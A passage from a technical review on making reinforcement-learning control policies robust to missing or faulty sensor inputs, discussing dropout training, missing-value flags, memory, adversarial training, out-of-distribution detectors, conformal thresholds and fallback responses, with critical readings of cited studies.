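An operator who copies this method also has to decide how to scale the readings during deployment, because a policy trained on scaled-up readings may respond too weakly to unscaled ones.

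The researchers trained policies with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They tested each in simulation on 120 plasma shapes, switching off the 33 channels that were unavailable in real sessions on the device. The mean distance between the actual and target boundary was 5.4 cm with a dropout rate of 0.1, 4.1 cm with 0.3 and 3.9 cm with 0.5. A policy trained with exactly those 33 channels missing had an error of 3.4 cm.

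A dropout rate of 0.5 gave a lower mean shape error than 0.3 but was worse in practice. For some shapes, the controller lost the x-point, the place where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and the plasma's edge then came to rest against the wall. The standard deviation of the x-point error across shapes was 1.6 cm at a rate of 0.3, 15.4 cm at 0.5 and 18.2 cm at 0.7. The mean shape error hardly reflects a few such failures because it is averaged over eight boundary points and 120 shapes.

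The number of channels hidden in training may explain part of this. At a rate of 0.3, an episode typically hides between 24 and 44 channels, so a real mask of 33 is within the usual range. The typical range is 5 to 18 at a rate of 0.1 and 46 to 68 at 0.5, so the policies trained at those rates had few training episodes with about 33 channels missing.

For the same reason, a policy trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 almost never receives all 114 channels in training. In the experiments, policies trained at 0.5 and 0.7 performed best with some sensors missing and got worse when all were present. A simple remedy would be to include some training episodes without dropout.

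Another result in the study weakens the case for dropout. To compare other parts of their method, the researchers trained a version without dropout and tested it with the same 33 channels missing. Its shape error was 4.0 cm and its x-point error 2.5 cm, compared with 4.1 and 2.6 cm for the policy trained with a dropout rate of 0.3. It is hard to explain why no dropout would work so much better than a rate of 0.1, but each setting had only one training run, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Several runs per setting would show whether dropout helped when these channels were missing.

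The policy's claimed ability to handle any set of sensors also has limits. With only 58 channels active, its shape error was 8.1 cm when the channels were chosen at random and 5.7 cm when they were the ones to which the network's shape estimate was most sensitive.

Sorokin and colleagues then used the policy to control the coils of the real DIII-D tokamak in two experimental runs. They shifted the target centre of the plasma by 2.5 cm between the runs and moved the target x-point by 5 cm during one run. They also compared the policy with DIII-D's conventional controller in a separate simulator. Each table cell gives the shape error followed by the x-point error, in centimetres.

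| Target | Learned policy, real device | Learned policy, simulator | Conventional controller, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma centre at 1.685 m | 3.41, 6.91 | 4.50, 2.76 | 1.87, 1.04 |
| X-point at 1.36 m | 2.58, 2.80 | 3.42, 2.50 | 2.73, 1.42 |
| X-point at 1.31 m | 3.16, 4.15 | 3.73, 2.63 | 2.65, 2.76 |

The learned policy kept the plasma in the intended configuration throughout, but the conventional controller, which the researchers had tuned for this operating point, had smaller shape errors in the simulator. They argue that the learned policy's advantage is its tolerance of missing sensors, but they don't report testing the conventional controller with sensors missing.

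Sorokin and colleagues suggest that a constant offset in the real magnetic readings may have caused the x-point error of 6.91 cm. If so, training with missing readings did not protect the policy against biased ones. The operators identified the broken sensors before each run and kept the same ones switched off throughout, so the experiments did not test a failure during a run. The researchers list this as future work. They name the reliance on one machine's geometry and on mean values for missing sensors as limitations.

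### Choosing what to hide

When some inputs carry much more information than others, a policy may come to rely on one and neglect the rest. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a real two-armed robot in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. The robot received images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the currents in its motors, which reflect contact forces. They trained it to imitate 100 human demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as closing a zip and folding a towel.

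The network uses attention, a calculation that gives each piece of input a weight. The method adds up the weights for vision, motor currents and language, and uses their shares $p_m$ as a measure of the network's dependence on each type of input. At every training step, it does the following:

1. In a random portion of the examples, blank out the type of input that had the largest share at the previous step.
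2. Calculate the new shares.
3. Update the network to reduce its error in imitating the demonstrations, with a small bonus for more even shares.

The loss function is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda H(p)$, where the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$ is largest when the shares $p_m$ are equal. The probability of blanking inputs rises to 60% early in training and returns to zero before the end, so the last part of training uses complete inputs.

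The researchers tested each task five times with all inputs and five times with intermittent vision loss. In the vision-loss trials, the robot had a 10% chance of receiving no images each time it planned a new block of actions.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

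The difference between 2 and 15 successes is probably too large to be due to chance. The totals for targeted dropout were equal, but results on individual tasks changed. Successes at pulling out a plug rose from three to five, while successes at folding a towel and throwing away rubbish each fell by one. With only five trials per task, these changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

The comparison with random dropout does not isolate the effect of choosing the dominant input, because random dropout also lacked the bonus for even shares. In the targeted version, that bonus had made the shares nearly equal before any dropout began. Random dropout may also have hindered learning by blanking the instruction more often, in a third of the steps at which dropout was active, compared with 5% for targeted dropout. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the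 selection method from that of the bonus.

They did not test longer losses of vision either. A robot that still receives camera images in nine out of ten blocks can correct a poor action soon afterwards, so the results don't show how well it would work with a broken camera.

*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) reconstructs a missing camera's input instead. The system searches stored demonstrations for ones that match the inputs still available, then combines their data for the missing camera. It needs no retraining when a camera fails, and it outperformed several trained policies in simulated tasks. But it selects an action sequence from the first observation and replays it without using later observations, so the tests provide little evidence about controlling a robot through an outage.

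### Flags and memory

A flag is an extra input that equals 1 when a reading is missing and 0 otherwise. Suppose harbour demand could be any whole number, the company replaces missing readings with 10, and the best response to a missing reading is still 16 cars. The policy then needs to send 10 cars when the reading is really 10 and 16 when it is missing, but it can't tell these cases apart because its input is 10 in both. Adding a flag lets it learn to send the reading plus six times the flag.

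A flag can also carry information that no estimate of the missing value could supply. In another example from Josse and colleagues, the outcome is $X$ when the reading is present and $3X$ when it is missing. Even if the exact value of $X$ were filled in, a model without the flag would give the wrong prediction. A missing reading could be similarly informative at a junction where a power cut disables both the traffic detector and the signals.

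The flags that mark missing inputs have to follow the same rules in training and in service. If training marks every hidden reading but the live system marks only readings that never arrive, a sensor stuck on one value will look valid to the policy. Training can include some unmarked faults, but the policy then has to recognise them from the other inputs or from earlier readings.

Memory lets a policy use earlier readings. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each step from the old list and the new observation. The list is a learned summary of the past and can serve as an approximate belief.

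In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) tested two kinds of memory in simulated robot-arm tasks. They first trained the memory network to reproduce expert actions and reconstruct observations, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning. During testing, they replaced the whole observation with zeros at random steps. The table gives success rates when 100%, 80% and 50% of observations arrived.

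| Task | Simple state-space memory | LSTM memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95, 45, 9% | 51, 27, 5% | 46, 24, 1% |
| Press a handle | 82, 62, 7% | 48, 28, 3% | 39, 20, 1% |
| Close a drawer | 54, 58, 62% | 72, 72, 66% | 64, 55, 37% |

According to the abstract, the method keeps up to 80% of its peak performance with half of the observations, but on the first two tasks even the better memory kept less than a tenth. On the plate task with 80% of observations, policies with and without memory all kept about half of their original success rate. The simple memory had a higher success rate there mainly because its success rate was already higher with complete observations.

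Memory clearly reduced the loss in the drawer task. Noronha and Liang suggest that closing a drawer, unlike some tasks, does not need precise, continuous information about position. The study doesn't establish how well memory would work after training with realistic gaps. The paper describes varying the share of hidden observations during training but also lists this as future work.

### Extra information during training

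Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return that will follow. Only the actor is used after training, so the critic can use information available only during training. In the bus-holding study, the critic received data on the whole fleet, while each bus acted only on its own position and spacing.

In the tokamak study, the critic also received the true distance between the plasma and its target, noise-free readings, and every input's rate of change. Without this information, the shape error rose from 4.0 to 4.9 cm and the x-point error from 2.5 to 3.4 cm. These figures also come from single training runs.

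A critic with access to all the inputs can train the actor to be suitably cautious when some of the actor's inputs are missing. When the harbour feed is down, the actor has to send the same number of cars on quiet and busy evenings. The critic still receives the actual demand as an input, so it scores each choice separately for the two kinds of evening. Sending 16 cars has the lowest average cost across both, so the actor learns to send 16.

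Imitating a fully informed expert would give a worse result. The expert sends 4 cars on half the evenings and 16 on the other half. When the feed is down, a policy trained to minimise its squared difference from the expert's actions sends 10. One that copies the expert's frequencies sends 4 or 16 at random. Both policies cost 12 on average, so hiding inputs during imitation does not by itself teach a policy how to act under uncertainty.

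Sorokin and colleagues also trained the actor to predict the distance between the current and target boundary from the available readings. Removing this task had almost no effect on the average reward, but the shape error rose from 4.0 to 4.8 cm and more episodes ended early. In the two real runs, the boundary positions derived from these predictions were, on average, within about 1.4 cm of a standard reconstruction.

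### The cost when all inputs are present

Adversarial training prepares a policy for the most harmful input errors instead of typical ones. It solves

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi \circ \nu}(s)$$

where the adversary $\nu$ changes each observation within set limits and $V^{\pi \circ \nu}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when it acts on the altered observations. In practice, training alternates between finding harmful errors for the current policy and improving the policy against them.

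*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this protection reduces performance on four simulated robots. The worst-case columns give the lowest average return under any attack tested.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst case | Adversarial training, worst case |
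|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training reduced the normal return by 32% to 72%. If each episode had either no attack or the worst one, adversarial training would give a higher average return only if the worst attack occurred in more than 44% to 74% of episodes. With random errors, ordinary training gave higher returns than adversarial training on all four robots. Adversarial training is therefore a poor way to handle ordinary sensor noise, though the worst case may matter more than the average if a single failure could destroy the robot.

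In Li and colleagues' model, the conflict need not exist. They allow only errors that leave the best action unchanged, so a single policy can be the best both with and without an adversary. But gradient-based training improves a policy in small steps and may stop where no small change helps. Li and colleagues argue that a strong adversary creates many such stopping points with low returns. They therefore adjust the adversary's strength during training and combine this with ordinary training. This gave higher returns than standard adversarial training, both with and without attacks.

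A missing input often changes the best action, so their result does not apply to it. Whether protecting against missing inputs has to reduce normal performance depends on whether the policy can tell when an input is missing. Suppose the harbour feed fails on 40% of evenings and the company enters 4 without flagging it as a substitute. The policy receives 4 on 70% of evenings, and more than a quarter of those are busy. Its best response is to send 16 cars every evening, at an average cost of 6. This wastes 12 cars on every quiet evening when the feed is working.

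With a flag, the policy can send 16 cars only when the feed is down and the correct number on all other evenings. The average cost falls to 2.4, and the protection adds nothing to it while the feed works. A real network may still lose some performance, because it has to learn many responses from limited data. With complete inputs, the robot trained with targeted dropout did not close the zip in any of its five trials, while the robot with ordinary training succeeded in three. An operator should therefore compare the retrained policy with the original on each task, both with every input present and during outages.

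## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A flag for missing harbour readings is useful only if software sets it correctly. That is easy when the feed returns nothing, but the software has to infer from the numbers whether readings are late, frozen or biased. A detector scores how much the current inputs differ from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Simple rules catch many faults without a detector, so an operator should start with those.

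### Plain data checks

- The age of a reading is the time since the sensor took it, which can differ greatly from the time since it arrived. A demand figure that reached the taxi company a minute ago may describe yesterday.
- A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative passenger load or 200 people on a bus that holds 70. It misses many default values, because a default of zero is often a possible reading.
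- A frozen-value check counts repeats. If a working passenger counter repeats its last value at one stop in five, independently, the chance of five repeats in a row is about 1 in 3,000. Such a check would have caught the Wi-Fi counter in Asti that reported one passenger almost without a break. The limit has to allow for quiet periods, because a night bus can stay empty for many stops.
- A missing flag records whether a reading arrived and whether the software replaced it.

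Comparing related inputs can expose a bias that passes all of these checks. For example, a bus is empty when it starts from the terminal, so if its passenger counter shows six people on board at that point, the counter miscounted earlier.

### Scoring a single set of readings

Rules for single inputs miss combinations of values that are plausible one by one but not together. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to score a combination:

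$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of current readings, $\mu$ contains their means in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the table of their variances and covariances. With one input, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, $D$ also rises if two inputs that normally rise and fall together stop doing so.

This distance assumes that the data form a single cluster around the mean. Harbour demand is either 4 or 16, so a reading of 10 has a distance of zero even though it never occurs. A kernel density estimate avoids the problem by placing a small bump on each of the $n$ training readings and adding the bumps up:

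$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, so it is high where there are few training readings. $K$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ is its width and $m$ is the number of inputs. With narrow bumps, a reading of 10 at the harbour gets a very high score. The method needs far more data as inputs are added. For example, dividing each of eight inputs into ten intervals gives 100 million cells, and most would be empty.

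A third score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings, $x$, into fewer numbers, $f(x)$, and then reconstructs the readings from them. The score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the reconstructing half of the network. Suppose two inputs are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. A simple autoencoder could store only the average of the two readings and restore both to that value. Readings of 2 and 0 would come back as 1 and 1, with an error of 2, which is 20 times the average error on normal data. But readings of 10 and 10 would come back unchanged, with an error of 0, although each is ten standard deviations above its input's mean.

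### How a historical average escapes detection

The training mean is the most typical value an input can have, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance. If all feeds fail and the operator replaces every reading with its training mean, the distance is zero, so the input gets the most normal score possible even though every actual reading is missing.

A single average among real readings can still stand out, because it breaks the correlations. Suppose two neighbouring districts have standardised demand readings with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance is

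$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

and, for normally distributed readings, it exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. If the first district reads 2 and the operator replaces the second reading with the average of 0, the squared distance is 21.1, well above that threshold. If the first district reads 0.5, it is only 1.3, and the substitute passes. Over many evenings, the detector would catch the average about 19% of the time.

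A better substitute is harder to detect. When the first district's reading is 2, regression estimates 1.8 for the second, and the squared distance is 4.0, which also raises no alarm. Regression estimates would raise an alarm only 0.2% of the time, less often than real readings do, because they lack the normal scatter.

Adding up the squared distances for ten successive readings improves detection. If the readings are independent, the 1% threshold for the total is 37.6, and the detector would catch the average in 71% of cases. But successive demand readings usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower.

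The program that enters a substitute has an exact record of which reading it replaced and when. The data pipeline should therefore report every substitution to the policy and the staff, so that nobody has to infer it from the numbers. The detector is then needed only for faults that the pipeline cannot identify.

### Scores that use time and actions

A detector can also look for unusual sequences, for example by scoring the mean, spread and slope of each input over a moving window instead of the individual readings. A historical average that stays the same for an hour has a normal mean but no spread, so this method can detect some substitutes that look normal in a single reading.

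The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and suits small, lasting changes:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the monitored quantity, $\nu$ is its normal mean and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a standardised reading acquires a bias of 1 and the allowance is 0.5. The sum then grows by about 0.5 per reading and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly ten readings. With normal, independent readings, it would cross that threshold about once every 930 readings.

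Neither method takes account of the policy's actions. A learned transition model does, by predicting the next state from the current state and action. In a version called PEDM, several networks each draw several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of them:

$$z_t = \min_{j,k} \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(j,k)} \big\rVert^2$$

where $j$ numbers the networks and $k$ their draws.

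On the bus line, such a model can detect some frozen readings but not a historical average entered in their place. Suppose the reading freezes when a bus is one minute late. The policy orders a one-minute correction, and the model predicts a deviation of 0.2 minutes at the next stop, but the reading is still 1. If traffic normally adds half a minute, an error of 0.8 minutes at every stop soon stands out. If the operator enters the historical average of 0 instead, the policy does nothing, the model predicts 0 and the next reading is 0, so the predictions match the readings even as the real bus falls further behind.

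Ensemble disagreement uses several transition models trained on different samples of the data. Its score is the variance of their predictions:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert \hat s_{t+1}^{(j)} - \bar s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is their mean prediction. The models tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The score does not compare the predictions with what happened next, so all the models can agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

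### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared all seven of these methods and an eighth on one trained policy. The policy lands a simulated spacecraft, using eight inputs, including position, speed and tilt, to decide whether to fire one of three engines or none. The eighth method, based on the Lyapunov exponent, finds the stretch of flight in the training data most similar to the current flight and measures how fast the current flight moves away from it.

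The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then tested them on nine faults, with 20 flights per fault. Every fault began a third of the way through the flight. They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

The researchers compared each score from a faulty flight with the score at the same step of a fault-free flight from the same starting conditions. This controls for the rise in some scores towards the end of any flight. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared the later part of each faulty flight with its earlier part, but 0.539 when they compared faulty flights with fault-free flights at the same step.

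The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal readings that would raise an alarm at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty ones. The last column gives the average number of steps to an alarm at the detector's own threshold, counted as 334, the maximum, if it raised none.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Steps to alarm |
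|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all inputs | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Inputs randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Values shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all inputs | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Transition model | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
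| Larger movements | Transition model | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | Transition model | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Gradually larger movements | Transition model | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real reading from a few steps earlier. The results also depend on how severe the fault is. The result for larger movements matches one from a separate test in which every movement was 2.2 times normal size, but the AUROC fell to 0.608 when movements were only 1.15 times normal size.

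Averaged over the nine faults, the ranking by AUROC differed greatly from the ranking by speed:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
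| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The first five faults in the table of faults affect the inputs. The researchers added them to recordings of normal flights, so the policy never acted on the faulty readings. The other four faults ran live in the simulator. Mittag and colleagues consider adding faults to recordings faithful for input faults, and it lets every detector score the same flight. But in live use, a wrong input changes the policy's actions, which then change the later inputs. On the bus line, a policy that treats delayed readings as current makes buses swing between late and early, and those swings could reveal the delay in the readings. The AUROC of 0.697 may therefore underestimate how easy delays are to detect in live use.

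None of the nine faults replaces an input with a steady average. The closest is the random loss of inputs, but it makes each reading jump between its true value and zero from step to step, which is easy to detect with window statistics. The near-perfect result for lost inputs is therefore weak evidence that a long outage filled with a plausible number would be detected. The result also comes from one policy in one simulated environment.

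### Choosing a threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, so it does not depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one to use the detector in service. Mittag and colleagues set the transition model's threshold at the highest score it gave to any held-out normal transition, while most other detectors used a high percentile. Faulty readings usually scored higher than normal ones from the same step, but often stayed below that threshold until late in the flight.

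In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later set the threshold for the same kind of detector at the 95th percentile of normal scores. The detector then raised an alarm after 12.5 steps on average. The faults and environments also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

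A short detection delay can also result from false alarms. If 5% of normal scores exceed the threshold, a detector with random scores would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps. In the lunar-lander tests, window statistics were the fastest to raise an alarm for delayed observations, after 73 steps on average. Their AUROC for that fault was only 0.533, so many of those alarms were probably due to chance. An operator should compare the time to an alarm during a fault with the time to a false alarm in normal operation.

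The number of false alarms also grows with the number of decisions. A detector that scores the taxi company's inputs once a minute, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, raises about 14 false alarms a day. If faults are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector ranks cases well. In the lunar-lander tests, the transition model flagged 38% of normal readings on average when its threshold was set to catch 95% of faulty ones. If 1% of readings were faulty, about 2.5% of its alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and the detection rate stayed the same, about half would be real.

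### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from normal data without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the method. The operator fits a detector on one set of normal readings and scores $n$ further normal readings that it has not used. For a new reading with score $s$, the conformal p-value is

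$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

if higher scores are more unusual. The count covers calibration readings that scored at least as high as the new one. The operator raises an alarm if $p$ is at most the chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$.

The guarantee holds because a normal reading's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration readings and $\alpha = 1\%$, the new score must exceed all 99 to raise an alarm. With only 50, the smallest possible p-value is about 2%, so no reading could raise an alarm at $\alpha = 1\%$.

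This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that a particular operator may have an unlucky one. With 99 readings and a target of 1%, about one operator in 20 would have a true false-alarm rate above 3%. With 999 readings, about one in 20 would have a rate above 1.6%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter calculation that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though it can make faults harder to detect.

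Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values, can raise too many false alarms because it assumes that the p-values are independent, when in fact they all depend on the same calibration set. If the operator tests three times as many new readings as there are calibration readings, the chance of a false alarm for the whole batch can be about 20% when it should be 5%.

The symmetry argument requires the readings to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this assumption fails when the order of the readings carries information. It does for taxi demand, because demand at 6 p.m. is similar to demand at 5:59 and demand in December differs from demand in June. The taxi company could instead calibrate on the highest score from each evening, because whole evenings are closer to exchangeable than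 single minutes. With 99 normal evenings, a threshold at the highest of those scores gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm on a new evening, if the evenings are exchangeable.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives calibration scores different weights to allow for gradual change. An operator who updates the calibration automatically should exclude suspected faults, since readings from a sensor that stays biased for months could otherwise come to be treated as normal.

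Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a detector will catch faults. A detector that outputs random numbers meets the same false-alarm limit, yet it flags faulty readings no more often than normal ones. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless claims a guaranteed detection rate. Its detector uses five generative networks that reconstruct the next state given the current one. It raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors are at or above a threshold taken from normal transitions.

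According to the paper, setting $\delta$ to 0.05 guarantees a detection rate of 95%. In the published algorithm, this puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of errors on normal data, so the detector would flag between 75% and 95% of normal transitions. Even then, there is no guaranteed limit on how many faults it could miss, because the calibration data contain no faults. A frozen or substituted reading may pass because it is easier to reconstruct than a real one.

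In the paper's tests that changed quantities such as gravity or disturbed the actions, the detector had a higher AUROC than PEDM, with 0.762 compared with 0.648 on the lunar lander and 0.814 compared with 0.799 on a four-legged robot. These tests do not measure how well it detects faulty sensors.

### Simpler scores and a negative result

More elaborate detectors do not always detect more. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed in 2024, calculates 794 statistics for each input over a moving window. Aljaafari and colleagues replaced them with two in their DEEDEE detector. One is the mean of the last ten readings, and the other is the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones:

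$$k_t = c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_t-x_{t-i})^2\right)$$

where $c$ and $\sigma$ are tuning constants. For each input, DEEDEE scores the two numbers with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values and counts how few splits separate a case from the rest. It then averages the scores over all inputs.

In 12 tests with correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE had a mean AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.62 for PEDM. Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. The paper states that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests, but in its reported results PEDM scored higher in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. DEEDEE did better than DEXTER in six tests, worse in five and equally well in one.

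DEEDEE would be poor at finding broken correlations because it scores each input separately. In the example of the two districts, readings of 2 and 0 are both ordinary on their own. A constant substitute might still stand out, since ten identical readings give the highest possible similarity, but Aljaafari and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that averaging over many inputs can hide a problem in one of them. With 30 district feeds, a faulty one contributes only a thirtieth of the score.

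The 2026 study of transition irreversibility tested a more ambitious idea. Its detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state and a second to work backwards from the next state to the current one. The score starts from the difference between their log-likelihoods:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

Mittag and colleagues hoped that this would cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in both directions. ACTI compares $i_t$ with its normal level at the same step of an episode, counts deviations above or below that level, and averages the last 20 results.

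One study tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main comparison used four faults: noise, lost inputs, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. ACTI had the highest mean AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was largest for the mildest faults (0.923 to 0.827).

The backward model, however, did not measurably improve detection. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC that did not differ significantly from ACTI's, did slightly better on a related measure of precision and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend this simpler version. More ordinary parts of the method explain its success. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and comparing each score with the normal level for the same step added 0.009. Across all severities, including the action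 in the models added 0.010.

In an earlier trial with one policy, the measured benefit of including the action was 0.09. That trial compared scores before and after the fault in the same episode, so a detector could appear to detect the fault when its scores were only drifting over time. On runs with no fault, eight of the 15 detectors gave significantly different scores early and late in an episode. An operator who reads a high AUROC in a supplier's report should therefore ask what the faulty readings were compared with.

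Delayed observations remained difficult to detect. The researchers could reliably vary the severity of this fault in only two of the six environments, where ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68.

With one input and normally distributed errors, counting deviations in both directions does not detect the fault in the bus whose readings are all replaced by 0. The transition model's errors are unusually small in this case, but even a run of perfect predictions would give the forward-only version a steady score of 0.71, close to the average of 0.68 in normal operation. A rule that looks for repeated values would find the fault within a few stops.

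### Unusual inputs and harmful inputs

All these scores measure how unusual the inputs are, not how much harm they do. If demand is 60% above average along a whole bus route, both passenger figures look abnormal and trigger a needless alarm, because the best hold in the simplified calculation is unchanged.

An ordinary input can also be harmful. If the taxi company enters 4 whenever the harbour feed fails, the policy sends too few cars, but a detector that uses only this input cannot tell the substitute from a real 4 on a quiet evening. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024) also found in experiments that harmless unusual events were difficult to distinguish from potentially unsafe ones, and they warned that standard evaluations can mislead.

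One remedy is to monitor the policy's results instead of its inputs. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy together with an upper bound on its expected cost in the training conditions. Their method raises an alarm if the costs in service are too high to be consistent with that bound. For example, a drone that ignores wall colour causes no alarm when the room is repainted, unless it starts hitting obstacles.

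Suppose the bound says that a policy fails in at most 10% of episodes, and the policy then fails in five out of ten. If the bound is correct and the episodes are independent, the chance of a result at least this bad is at most about 4%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Farid and colleagues detected changes within a handful of trials, with drones and robot arms as well as in simulation. But the alarm comes only after the policy has performed badly, and the operator has to be able to measure that performance. A taxi company that records only completed trips, for example, can't count the customers who gave up.

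How the operator averages the loss affects how soon an alarm comes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful change as an excessive rise in a model's loss and monitors the average loss since the start. Suppose the loss averages 0.1 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 0.5. The running average takes another 143 steps to reach 0.15. If the jump comes after only 100 steps, the average reaches 0.15 in 15 steps. Restarting the average each day would shorten the wait for faults that begin late.

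The definition of harm also determines which alarms count as false. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that classify rows of data tables, calls a change harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the smallest drop distinguishable from chance with 1,280 samples. It counts alarms for smaller drops as false. For a bus or taxi policy, a smaller loss could still be expensive if it continued for months, so the limit should depend on the cost of the fault. An operator can estimate that cost by simulating outages, and can use the same simulations to test whether a detector catches the most expensive faults before they do most of their damage.

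## Deciding what to do when an input is lost

When the harbour feed fails or a detector raises an alarm, the taxi company still has to send its cars somewhere. It can prepare several responses in advance:

- Continue with a substitute. This needs the least preparation, and it is reasonable if tests show that losing the input does little harm.
- Switch to a policy trained without the input. In the simulated evenings, this worked better than giving the original policy the historical average. But the company may need a separate policy for each group of inputs that fail together.
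- Hand over to a fallback controller, such as the even-headway rule in Chicago. A simple rule is easier to check than a network and needs fewer inputs, but it usually performs worse than a policy trained for the gap.
- Regain the reading, for instance by phoning the harbour or turning a robot's working camera towards its blind side. This takes time or money.
- Stop. A ground robot can usually do so safely, but an aeroplane has to circle instead.
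- Ask a person. This works if there is enough time and the person has information that the policy lacks.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency that unfolded too quickly for a person to help. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to end the dive. During the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

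An operator can also use several responses in turn. For example, a bus policy might use an average for two or three stops while a supervisor finds out where the buses are.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

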